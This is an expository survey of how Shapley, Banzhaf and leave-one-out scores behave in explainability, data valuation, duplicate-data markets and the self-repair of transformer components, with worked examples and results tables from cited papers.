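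The main argument for filling in from correlation is that independent draws create inputs that never occur. In the example, they require running the model on x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where no data constrain its output. A model that returned x₂ instead of x₁ would make the same predictions on all real inputs, but independent draws would give all the credit to x₂. Filling in from correlation gives both models the same scores. It also reflects that knowing x₂ is enough to predict the output.

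*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach as standard for Shapley value explanations. The drawback is that evaluators rarely know the true distribution of the absent features and have to estimate it.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) offers a compromise that multiplies the prediction for each filled-in input by how common that input is, so combinations that never occur contribute zero. Under its version of the dummy axiom, a feature is guaranteed to score zero only if it affects neither the prediction nor the likelihood of the input. In the example, with absent inputs set to 0, the full coalition is worth 1/2 and all others 0, so x₂ still gets half the credit.

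The most recent work, *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), distinguishes several meanings of "irrelevant" and treats the choice between them as dependent on what one wants to know. For example, demographic parity, one definition of a fair model, requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute. Suppose x₂ is that attribute and x₁ always equals it. The model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ then fails the test even though it never uses x₂. The non-zero score for x₂ that Sundararajan and Najmi consider a false alarm would be a correct warning that the model is unfair by this definition.

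An evaluator who wants to know about causes in the world, rather than in the model, needs more than data. *cc-Shapley* (2026) measures a feature's importance while setting the other features by intervention, which generally requires a causal model of how the data arise.

A feature can also have a positive Shapley value although it adds nothing to the full model. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ determines X₂ and X₂ determines X₃, each with some random noise, and X₃ determines the outcome. A model that has X₃ gains nothing from X₁, so the leave-one-out score of X₁ is zero. Its Shapley value is positive because X₁ can improve predictions in coalitions without X₃.

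MinShap, a recent alternative, uses a feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of the average, so it also gives X₁ a score of zero. It is reliable only if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The earlier model that predicts whether two random bits differ breaks this condition. Each bit is useless alone, so MinShap gives both a score of zero even though the model needs them.

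### When help and harm cancel out

Take a model with three yes-or-no inputs that returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. All three inputs are 1, and the evaluator sets absent inputs to 0. A coalition is then worth 1 if it has one or three members and 0 otherwise. Each input adds 1 to the empty coalition, subtracts 1 from each of the two coalitions of one, and adds 1 to the coalition of two. Its scores are:

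- Banzhaf value: (1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 4 = 0
- Shapley value: (1 − 1 + 1) / 3 = 1/3
- Leave-one-out score: 1

So a player that changes the result of every coalition it joins can have a Banzhaf value of zero. This zero also depends on how the evaluator fills in absent inputs. If fair coin tosses replace them, the expected output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are present. Each input therefore changes the expected output only when it joins the other two, so its Banzhaf value is 1/8 and its Shapley value is 1/6.

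Positive and negative contributions can cancel out in the Shapley value too. Naudot and colleagues construct a game with three features in which x₁ alone is worth 1, x₂ and x₃ together are worth 1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Feature x₁ adds 1 to the empty coalition but subtracts 1 when it joins the other two. Features x₂ and x₃ each add 1 when joining the other but subtract 1 when joining x₁. All three features have Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero, so an explanation based on either would show no influence for any of them. The leave-one-out score is −1 for x₁ and zero for the others.

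Naudot and colleagues compare the indices on several principles relevant to what a score of zero means. In the table, a game is strictly monotone if adding a player always raises the value.

| Principle | Leave-one-out score | Banzhaf, Shapley and Owen values |
|---|---|---|
| A dummy player scores zero | Always | Always |
| Unless every coalition is worth zero, at least one player has a non-zero score | Only guaranteed in strictly monotone games | Only guaranteed in monotone games |
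| A player's score is positive, zero or negative according to whether the full coalition gains, stays the same or loses by having that player | Always | Only guaranteed in strictly monotone games |
| The score equals the size of that gain or loss | Always | Not guaranteed |

The guarantee about signs is of little use for the Banzhaf and Shapley values. In a strictly monotone game, every player adds value to every coalition it joins, so no player can score zero or less. In an ordinary vote, the guarantee fails. For example, B has a positive Banzhaf value in [3; 2, 1, 1], but the full coalition still wins without B.

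It is unclear how often contributions cancel out in real models. For versions of the Shapley value that set features by intervention, Raskutti and colleagues know of no general condition that rules cancellation out and no evidence that it is common. A simple check for cancellation is to average the absolute values of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions. This average is zero only for a dummy, and it is 1 in the example with an odd number of inputs.

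### Training data with scores near zero

A near-zero score can also mean that a component does useful work that many others could also do. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* with a classifier that labels a new point by a majority vote of the closest training points. The training points are the players, and a coalition is worth 1 if it labels a test point correctly and 0 if it mislabels it, ties or is empty.

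One experiment used the five closest points and a small two-dimensional dataset. When a test point lay well inside its own class, the training points around it had Banzhaf values close to zero. To see why in a simpler case, suppose there are 20 training points, all with the right label. Any one of them is enough for a correct prediction, so each changes the result only when added to the empty coalition. Its Banzhaf value is 1/2¹⁹, about two in a million, and its Shapley value is 1/20. But without all 20, the classifier could not make a prediction.

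Zhang and colleagues interpret such scores as a sign that the test point has enough support and that more data would not help. This is reasonable, but deleting the points around it together may still be unsafe. The section "What do the indices do with redundant copies?" covers similar zeros caused by exact duplicates.

The researchers then added training points with random labels in a far corner of the dataset. They report that these points all had Banzhaf values of zero and that the original points' values did not change. The total Shapley value of the original points, by contrast, fell by more than 25 per cent.

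Small coalitions explain the difference. A distant point gets a vote only if fewer than five closer points are present. If there are 50 closer points, the Banzhaf value in effect includes each with probability one half, so the chance that fewer than five are present is about one in 4.5 billion. The Shapley value uses a random order of joining, and the chance that fewer than five join before the distant point is 5/51, or nearly 10 per cent. Distant noise does not change the value of the full dataset, and Shapley values must add up to that value, so any net credit for the noise is subtracted from the original points' total.

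A noise point with the right label for a test point cannot score exactly zero on it. Adding the noise point to the empty coalition makes the prediction correct, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a point with the right label never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Its Banzhaf value is therefore positive, though too small to notice.

The Banzhaf value thus gives nearly the same score to noise and to useful points that other points can replace. Removing each group as a whole would distinguish them, since the prediction for the test point depends on the points around it and not on the noise.

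### Inputs that don't matter for one prediction

A model may use a feature in general even though that feature makes no difference to one particular prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) started a dispute over whether the feature should then score zero. It calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

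Huang and Marques-Silva found classifiers in which irrelevant features had non-zero Shapley values, relevant features had values of zero, and irrelevant features ranked above relevant ones. They calculated the values exactly, so estimation noise did not cause these results.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives an especially simple example, a model with two independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

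| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. Since x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0 and x₂ has one of 1/4. Fixing x₁ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, but fixing it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, so the two changes cancel. Fixing x₂ first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4, and fixing it after x₁ changes nothing.

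Independent draws do not solve this problem, because the inputs are already independent. Such draws guarantee a score of zero only for an input that the model never uses, and this model uses x₂ whenever x₁ is 0.

One can defend the ordinary Shapley value as a way to divide up the difference between the output and its average, since learning that x₂ is 1 does raise the expected output. But the zero for x₁ doesn't mean that x₁ had no effect, because if x₁ had been 0, the output would have been 3/2.

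The first examples used only yes-or-no features and two classes, so they could have been special cases. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, extended them to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outscore relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, but left open how common such functions are. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) found similar failures in smooth regression models.

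In 2024 Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem to the value function instead of the Shapley value, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position. They proposed setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The new game is a vote where the sufficient sets are the winning coalitions and the irrelevant features are the dummies. It is monotone, so a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

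Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. They also tried a change that takes less computation, in which v(S) is the share of possible inputs that keep the original prediction when S is fixed. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, the standard SHAP tool ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified tool never did. However, these trees came from earlier work on misleading scores, and the modified method does not guarantee correct rankings for other models.

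Other researchers proposed their own alternatives rather than defending the ordinary scores. Biradar and colleagues applied several voting power indices to the minimal sufficient sets. Yu and colleagues scored each feature by how often it appears in those sets, which is how the Holler-Packel index treats minimal winning coalitions. Their score therefore produces the same odd rankings as that index. If a classifier followed the earlier rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15] and all five features were present, the feature with weight 20 would score below those with weight 15.

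A value function that returns only 0 or 1 also gives all insufficient sets the same value, however close they come to guaranteeing the prediction. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) instead counts adversarial examples, which here are inputs that change the prediction by altering a minimal set of features. Fixing a coalition's features rules out some of these examples, and the coalition's value depends on how many. In the paper's example with three features, any two are sufficient, so the previous repair gives each feature 1/3. There are seven adversarial examples, of which six alter feature 3, five alter feature 1 and three alter feature 2. Both the Shapley and the Banzhaf versions of the score rank the features in that order. For decision trees, both can be computed in polynomial time.

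In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still describe the ordinary use of Shapley values in explanation as provably lacking in rigour. In a 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva presents a successor to SHAP called nuSHAP.

Sufficiency requires a guarantee over every combination of input values, including those that never occur. In the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with inputs that always agree, the repair based on sufficient sets gives x₂ a score of zero, although x₂ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 on all real data. Anyone who objects to independent draws because they include impossible inputs will object to this score for the same reason.

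## What do the indices do with redundant copies?

A part can score close to zero because other parts could do the same work, as happened with training points that lay well inside their own class. Exact copies make the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a system has one job, and any of its m identical parts can do it alone. Every coalition with at least one member is worth 1, so a part contributes only when it joins the empty coalition. It comes first in 1/m of the orders of joining, so its Shapley value is 1/m. Only one of the 2ᵐ⁻¹ coalitions it could join is empty, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹. Its leave-one-out score is zero whenever m is at least 2.

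| Identical parts | Shapley, each | Shapley, total | Banzhaf, each | Banzhaf, total | Leave-one-out, each | Leave-one-out, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 0 | 0 |

The system does the job equally well in every row. The Shapley values always add up to 1, but the Banzhaf total shrinks as parts are added, and with eleven parts it is about 0.01. An engineer who added up Banzhaf values to see which functions matter would overlook the function with the most backups. Scoring the whole group of copies as a single player avoids this, since the group then gets 1 on all three measures.

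### Spares and necessities

Now suppose the job needs all m parts. A part then contributes only when it joins all the others. It comes last in 1/m of the orders, and only one of the 2ᵐ⁻¹ coalitions of the other parts contains them all. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/m and its Banzhaf value is 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, the same as for redundant copies. For example, each of five backup servers and each link in a five-link chain has a Shapley value of 1/5 and a Banzhaf value of 1/16, although the servers can still do the job after four of them fail, while the chain fails if any link breaks.

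The two games are duals. The dual of a game gives each coalition the value that would be lost if that coalition left the full one:

dual value of S = v(N) − v(N without S)

If any part can do the job alone, the full coalition loses its value only when every part leaves, so the dual is the game that needs all the parts. In general, a player adds as much to a coalition S in the dual as it adds in the original game to the coalition of all other players outside S. With n players, this swaps coalitions of size s with coalitions of size n − 1 − s. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give coalitions of these two sizes the same weight, so each value is the same in a game and its dual, whether or not the game is monotone.

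The leave-one-out score puts all its weight on the largest coalition, so it separates the two cases, giving 0 to each server and 1 to each link. But it also gives 0 to a dummy, so it takes two scores to separate all three cases. In a monotone game, a part with a positive Shapley value and a leave-one-out score of 0 is useful in some coalitions, but the full system works equally well without it.

The pairwise interaction index looks at two players together. For players i and j and a coalition S of the others, their interaction is

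v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

and the index averages this over all S. A negative value means that the two players overlap, and a positive one that they depend on each other. (The overlap between two lots of data, used earlier to explain shell companies, is this quantity with the sign reversed.) When m = 2, the only possible S is the empty coalition:

- Spares: 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
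- Necessities: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

With more parts, the interaction between each pair keeps its sign but moves closer to zero. If every S counts equally, each pair's interaction is −1/8 when any one of five parts is enough and +1/8 when all five are needed.

Two parts can have an interaction of zero and still depend on each other. In a three-member committee that decides by majority, two members need each other if the third votes no, and either can replace the other if the third votes yes. These two cases must cancel because majority rule among three voters is its own dual, and taking the dual reverses the sign of every pairwise interaction.

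### Copying for profit

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, ask whether a player can raise its total score by copying its data. They study submodular games, which have diminishing returns, meaning that a player never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller coalition within it. In a replication, one player makes k copies of its data and takes part under k + 1 names. Each copy adds as much as the original to a coalition of other players, but adds nothing to a coalition that already holds the original or another copy. A score is replication robust if the k + 1 names together never get more than the player got before copying.

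They prove that making a single copy in such a game never lowers the copier's total Shapley value and leaves the total Banzhaf value unchanged.

Only the first name to join gets any credit for the copied data, so the copier's total Shapley value is the average amount the data adds when that name joins. With more copies, the first name tends to join earlier. If returns are diminishing, data adds more on average when fewer others are present, so the total rises. Under the Banzhaf value, with k extra copies, each name gets credit only if the other k are absent, which is true of one coalition in 2ᵏ. There are k + 1 names, so copying multiplies the total by (k + 1)/2ᵏ. This factor is 1 for one extra copy, in line with 2-efficiency, and 3/4 for two. These factors are the Banzhaf totals in the table of identical parts.

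In Han and colleagues' three-player example, the copier adds a value of 3 to the empty coalition, 2 on average to a coalition of one, and 1 to the coalition of two.

| Copies made | Shapley weights on 3, 2 and 1 | Shapley total | Banzhaf weights on 3, 2 and 1 | Banzhaf total | Leave-one-out total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| One | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 7/3 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 2 | 0 |
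| Two | 3/5, 3/10, 1/10 | 5/2 | 3/16, 3/8, 3/16 | 3/2 | 0 |

Further copies bring the copier's total Shapley value closer to 3, the value of the copier's data on its own, but each copy adds less than the one before. The copier's total Banzhaf value falls towards zero as copies are added.

Han and colleagues also use the weights to test any semivalue. A semivalue is replication robust in all submodular games if and only if copying never raises the total weight on coalitions with at most p members, for any p and any number of copies. The Shapley value fails at p = 0, where copying raises the weight from 1/3 to 1/2. The Banzhaf value, the leave-one-out score and a new score called the Robust Shapley value all pass. The Robust Shapley value reduces the weight of each small coalition to that of a middle-sized one. In the example, it gives the copier 3/2 without copying and 4/3 with one copy.

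Without diminishing returns, copying can lower the copier's total Shapley value. Suppose the copier's data is useless alone and worth 1 together with a partner's. Adding one copy lowers the copier's total from 1/2 to 1/3, because at least one of the two copies now usually joins before the partner, who then gets the credit. The Banzhaf factor of (k + 1)/2ᵏ does not depend on diminishing returns, so it applies here too.

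Han and colleagues tested their results on neural networks trained on several owners' data, with accuracy as the value function.

| Task | Honest owners | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| Forest type from ten measurements (Covertype) | Five, with 1,000 examples each | The same 1,000 examples under up to five names |
| Small images (CIFAR-100), divided among the owners in several ways | Four | The same images under up to four names |
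| Larger images (Tiny ImageNet) | Three, with 2,000 images each | The same 2,000 images under up to three names |

In every setting, the copier's share of the total score rose with the number of copies under the Shapley value, but not under the Banzhaf or Robust Shapley value. The leave-one-out score varied with the randomness of training. The games also roughly fitted the theory. Owners' average contributions fell as coalitions grew, and a copy added almost nothing to coalitions with more members than there were honest owners.

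These results are shares of the total, and shares do not always follow the same trend as the scores themselves, though Han and colleagues say they do. In a market where two sellers hold the same data, dividing by the total removes the Banzhaf value's protection.

### The cost to honest owners

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) describes such a market. Sellers A and B have identical data, which is worth 1 to a buyer, and A then submits a second copy. To discourage copying, the paper multiplies each dataset's Shapley value by e^(−λs), where s is the dataset's total similarity to everything else on sale and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Identical datasets have a similarity of 1. The table applies this rule, with λ = 1, and several others.

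| Rule | A and B before, each | A after, both copies | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Robust Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value with similarity penalty | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

B has done nothing wrong, but A's copy reduces B's score under every rule except leave-one-out, which already gave B nothing. Under the similarity penalty, A loses half its payment and B loses three quarters. A seller who could absorb the loss might copy a rival's data just to hurt the rival.

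The penalty also costs the two sellers 63 per cent of their payment before anyone has copied anything. A weaker penalty would help only up to a point. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a penalty factor f resists copying if and only if

(c + 1) × f(x + c) ≤ f(x)

for every number of copies c and every level of similarity x. With c = 1, this means that one more identical dataset has to cut the payment at least in half. Even the mildest penalty that works would give A and B 1/4 each and leave half the value unpaid.

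They also prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and resist copying. A buyer who sees three identical datasets can't tell whether they come from three sellers or two. Dividing the full value equally is fair to three honest sellers, but if A owns two of the datasets, A gets two thirds. The Banzhaf value treats identical datasets equally and resists copying, but it doesn't always pay out the full value.

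The shortfall gets much worse when many owners have similar data. Suppose ten hospitals each collect their own records, and any one hospital's records are enough to train the model. The Shapley value gives each hospital 1/10, but the Banzhaf value gives each 1/512, so all ten together get about 2 per cent of what their data is worth. This seems a poor way to pay people for honest work, even if it deters fraud.

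A low score is more reasonable when the purpose is to choose data, because the buyer could drop any of the ten hospitals without loss. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) assumes that a data point loses value when similar points join the training set. Han and colleagues find the same preference for rarity in a game where 20 possible sites for a facility serve 50 customers. The Banzhaf value ranks a site far from the others higher than the Shapley value does, and a site with several close neighbours lower.

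The Shapley value does not reward typical data generously either. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study one fixed dataset in a market of I owners, where the other owners' datasets are random draws from one population. When I is large, the dataset's Shapley value is approximately the product of three factors:

- its size relative to the average dataset
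- how much its content differs from the population's in ways that affect performance
- (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I

The last factor is about 0.052 for 100 owners and 0.0075 for 1,000. The second factor is close to zero for a dataset that resembles the whole population, so its owner gets even less than you would expect from the last factor alone. Tamine and colleagues assume that performance depends on the mix of the pooled data, not its amount, so the result fits markets with plenty of data better than ones where every extra record helps.

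### Recognising copies

A buyer could protect honest owners by working out which datasets are copies, but copiers can make this harder by changing each copy slightly. These changes gain them little under a robust score, which does not rely on detection. Han and colleagues prove that if an altered copy adds at most ε to any coalition that already holds another copy, the alterations raise the copier's total by at most (k + 1)ε.

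Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, developed a method that groups similar records before scoring them:

1. Link any two records that are more similar than a chosen threshold, and treat all records connected by links as one cluster.
2. Replace each cluster with a representative, so that extra copies do not affect training.
3. Calculate a semivalue with the clusters as players.
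4. Divide each cluster's score among the accounts that submitted its records.

They tested it on an artificial classification task with eight providers, each with 60 examples. One provider split its data among several accounts and added duplicates. The table shows its total payment as a multiple of what it would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Scoring method | Several accounts, no copies | Several accounts with exact or near-duplicates |
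|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| Banzhaf value, not normalised | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value of clusters | 1.61 | 0.96 |

Under the ordinary Shapley value, most of the gain came from using several accounts, and the duplicates added little. Clustering removed the gain when the provider had duplicated data, but not when it had only divided its data among accounts, because similarity between records does not show who owns the accounts.

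The method can also do harm when it puts independent owners in the same cluster. If the buyer divides a cluster's score equally among accounts, an attacker grouped with one honest owner gets half the score with one account and three quarters with three. Burnat and Davidson found that at a false-merge rate of 40 per cent, the attacker earned 2.46 times the honest payment, more than with no clustering. Missing some duplicates did less harm, with the attacker earning at most 1.13 times the honest payment. Dividing each cluster's score according to how many representative records each account supplied roughly halved the damage from false merges.

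The usable range of similarity thresholds depends on the kind of data. On a set of photographs (CIFAR-10), a threshold of 0.90 or higher removed the attacker's gain. On news articles, the threshold had to be 0.90 or lower, and at 0.95 or above the attacker earned 1.78 times the honest amount. If the threshold is too low, chains of resemblance (A resembles B, B resembles C) join most of the market into one cluster. Burnat and Davidson predict the usable range by simulating these chains before any attack. For a new image collection (STL-10), they predicted that thresholds from 0.78 upwards would work. The attacker's payment was 1.70 times the honest amount at 0.75 and almost exactly equal to it from 0.80 upwards. The test used the same kind of artificial near-duplicates as the earlier ones, so it is weak evidence about paraphrases or more inventive disguises.

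If the buyer knows which dataset came first, similarity matters less. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Data Value*, sort contributions into groups by their documented order of production. They calculate Shapley values only within each group, with all earlier groups already included, so a group's total is what it adds to the data before it. A group of pure copies gets zero, and the originals keep their full value.

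In a simulation of 100 markets with three original datasets each, the originals' total under the ordinary Shapley value fell to one half when a set of copies entered the market, and to one third after a second set. Under the ordered method, it did not change. The ordered method also gave credit for useful derivatives. When a later group added examples of an under-represented class and accuracy improved, this method credited the improvement to that group, while the ordinary Shapley value gave the group almost nothing and credited most of the gain to the original data.

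This requires reliable records of where data came from, and it can treat someone who independently supplies the same data later like a copier. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, two contributors supply identical data at different stages of training. The method credits the first with the 5 units of performance it adds and the second with the 1 unit it adds. If either copy alone would have added 5 units, the ordinary Shapley value gives each contributor 3. Which division is fairer depends on whether the second contributor copied the first, did the same work independently, or merely had its data used later.

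Other designs change what they pay for. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, require every party to bring training data and a prediction task of its own. They keep the Shapley formula but apply it to new value functions, and each party's payoff depends on how much its own model improves and how much its data helps the others. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) compares payment rules for open contests where anyone can enter under several names. Raffles and prizes for the best few entries reward extra identities, but paying for each step of progress does not. As in the ordered method, a copy that arrives after the original earns nothing because it adds nothing new.

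### Near-duplicates and memorisation

Redundant copies also distort scores that aren't used for payment. Researchers measure how far a language model has memorised a training record by the record's self-influence, which is how much including the record in the training data improves the model's prediction of it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) estimated self-influence in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* by training 1,000 versions of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, on random selections of questions and answers. Each selection included each record with probability one half, so self-influence here is a Banzhaf value, where v is the negative of the model's loss on that record.

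They used 1,000 unique records and another 100 that each appeared in five versions: the original and four near-duplicates, each with one word or word fragment of the answer replaced. To measure memorisation directly, they gave the trained models the questions and compared the generated answers with the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Self-influence | Similarity of generated answer to real answer |
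|---|---|---|
| Unique records | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| Records with near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of those without, yet the models reproduced their answers about five times as well. Anyone using self-influence to find privacy risks would have looked at the wrong records. The score is low because when one version is removed, the others still teach the model almost the same answer. If any one version had been enough to teach the answer, with the others adding nothing, the table of identical parts suggests that the score would have fallen to a sixteenth. The smaller drop suggests that each additional version still taught the model something.

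Redundancy also makes it harder to trace what a model has learned back to its sources. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) varies redundancy in a language model's training documents separately from other factors and finds that redundancy makes attribution less accurate.

Meeus and colleagues found a better warning sign by also measuring how much every other record affects the prediction. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates, because the near-duplicates affected the prediction almost as much as the record itself did. They also calculated this ratio for 20,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Among photographs with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

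## Do the indices find backup parts inside a neural network?

Neural networks often contain parts that can partly replace each other, though rarely exact copies. Researchers look for important parts by switching them off one at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this goes wrong when either of two parts is enough for a task. Removing just one does little harm, so each looks unimportant even though removing both does a lot. A power index should do better, because it also counts coalitions in which the backup is missing. How much better it does depends on how the researcher removes parts and how many the network can lose before it stops working.

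Most of the recent experiments use transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer uses several attention heads in parallel to move information between words. An MLP layer then processes the information at each word separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score each possible next word.

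### Ways to remove a part

Researchers switch off a neuron or an attention head by replacing its output, usually with zero, its average output over many inputs, or its output on some other input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also tries the output of a different head, chosen at random.

Each choice of replacement output creates a different game. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 whatever the input, and later layers adjusted to this during training. Replacing its output with the average changes nothing, so the neuron is a dummy player. Replacing it with zero could ruin the model's predictions. The neuron would then get a high score, although it carries no information about the input.

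The researcher also has to decide how much later parts of the network may react to a removal. Removing one head changes the input to later layers, which can change which words later heads attend to. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) compares ordinary removal with removal that keeps later heads' attention patterns fixed as they were in the intact model, and reports similar results for the two.

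### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, calculated Shapley values for the parts of a large image classifier, Inception-v3. The players were its 17,216 filters, each of which looks for one pattern throughout an image. Ghorbani and Zou removed a filter by fixing its output at its average, without retraining the network, and used accuracy as the value function. They estimated the scores as follows:

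1. Put the filters in a random order and remove them one by one, recording how much accuracy changes each time.
2. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, stop and count the contributions of all remaining filters in that order as zero.
3. Repeat with new orders, but take further measurements only for filters that might still move into or out of the top 100.

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

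Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for recognising one kind of object, excluding the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For carousels, they compared the Shapley value with neuron conductance, another score based on how the output responds to small changes inside the network.

| Score used to choose the filters | Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 | After removing 20 |
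|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20% | 8% |
| Neuron conductance | 64% | 40% |

The Shapley value was also more effective overall than the leave-one-out score across four kinds of object. So it is good at finding groups of filters that a network needs. The result is weaker evidence that it finds backups, since a filter can reach the top 20 because nothing can replace it.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on backups. They trained a smaller network with dropout, which switches off random parts during training so that the network spreads its work more widely. Its Shapley values were closer to zero than those of a network trained without dropout, and removing its top filters hurt its performance less, though removing the top 30 still ruined it.

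### Language models that compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that language models compensate for missing parts even when trained without dropout. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured how far the score of the model's top-ranked next word fell.

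They also calculated how much the layer itself had added to that score. For most layers and prompts, removing the layer lowered the score by less than this amount, even though one would expect a drop at least that large, since removal also disrupts later layers. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

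Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they removed single heads from several families of models. Their main experiment used a million words and word fragments of ordinary text. Compensation was usually partial and varied widely from word to word, even for the same head. It sometimes exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

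Part of this effect comes from rescaling rather than backups. Before a model calculates its word scores, it rescales the running total to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the rescaling enlarges what the other parts contributed. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets about 30 per cent of a head's own contribution. The effect also depends on how the head is removed. For one head they examined, the rescaling boosted the other contributions on 91 per cent of words when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every word when they replaced it with zero.

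Groups of heads can hide more redundancy than single heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studies induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In GPT-2-large, removing the five clearest examples destroyed only 3.6 per cent of the model's gain from repeated text, while removing the whole community of 184 heads around them destroyed all of it. But the larger removal also severely damaged predictions of ordinary text, cutting the typical probability of the correct next word by a factor of about 120, so it is hard to tell how much of the lost gain came from losing backups and how much from general breakdown.

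In four models where the five heads did matter by themselves, the loss from removing them plus the loss from removing the rest of the community came to well over the loss from removing both together. The paper describes this as overlap, but it is what one would expect of parts that need each other, since removing either one loses the whole job. If the parts were backups for each other, the two separate losses would add up to less than the loss from removing both.

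### Backups and brakes

McGrath and colleagues found a second kind of compensation that needs no backup part. Late MLP layers often lower the score of the word that earlier layers favour, and they lower it less when an attention layer stops promoting that word. Towards the end of the network, this effect accounted for almost all of the compensation.

A small game shows how the indices treat backups and brakes. Suppose part P adds 1 to the correct word's score. In one network, Q is a backup that adds 0.7 if P is missing. In the other, Q is a brake that subtracts 0.7 if P is present.

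| | Q is a backup | Q is a brake |
|---|---|---|
| Value with P only | 1 | 1 |
| Value with Q only | 0.7 | 0 |
| Value with both | 1 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out score of P | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value of P | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out score of Q | 0 | −0.7 |
| Shapley value of Q | 0.35 | −0.35 |

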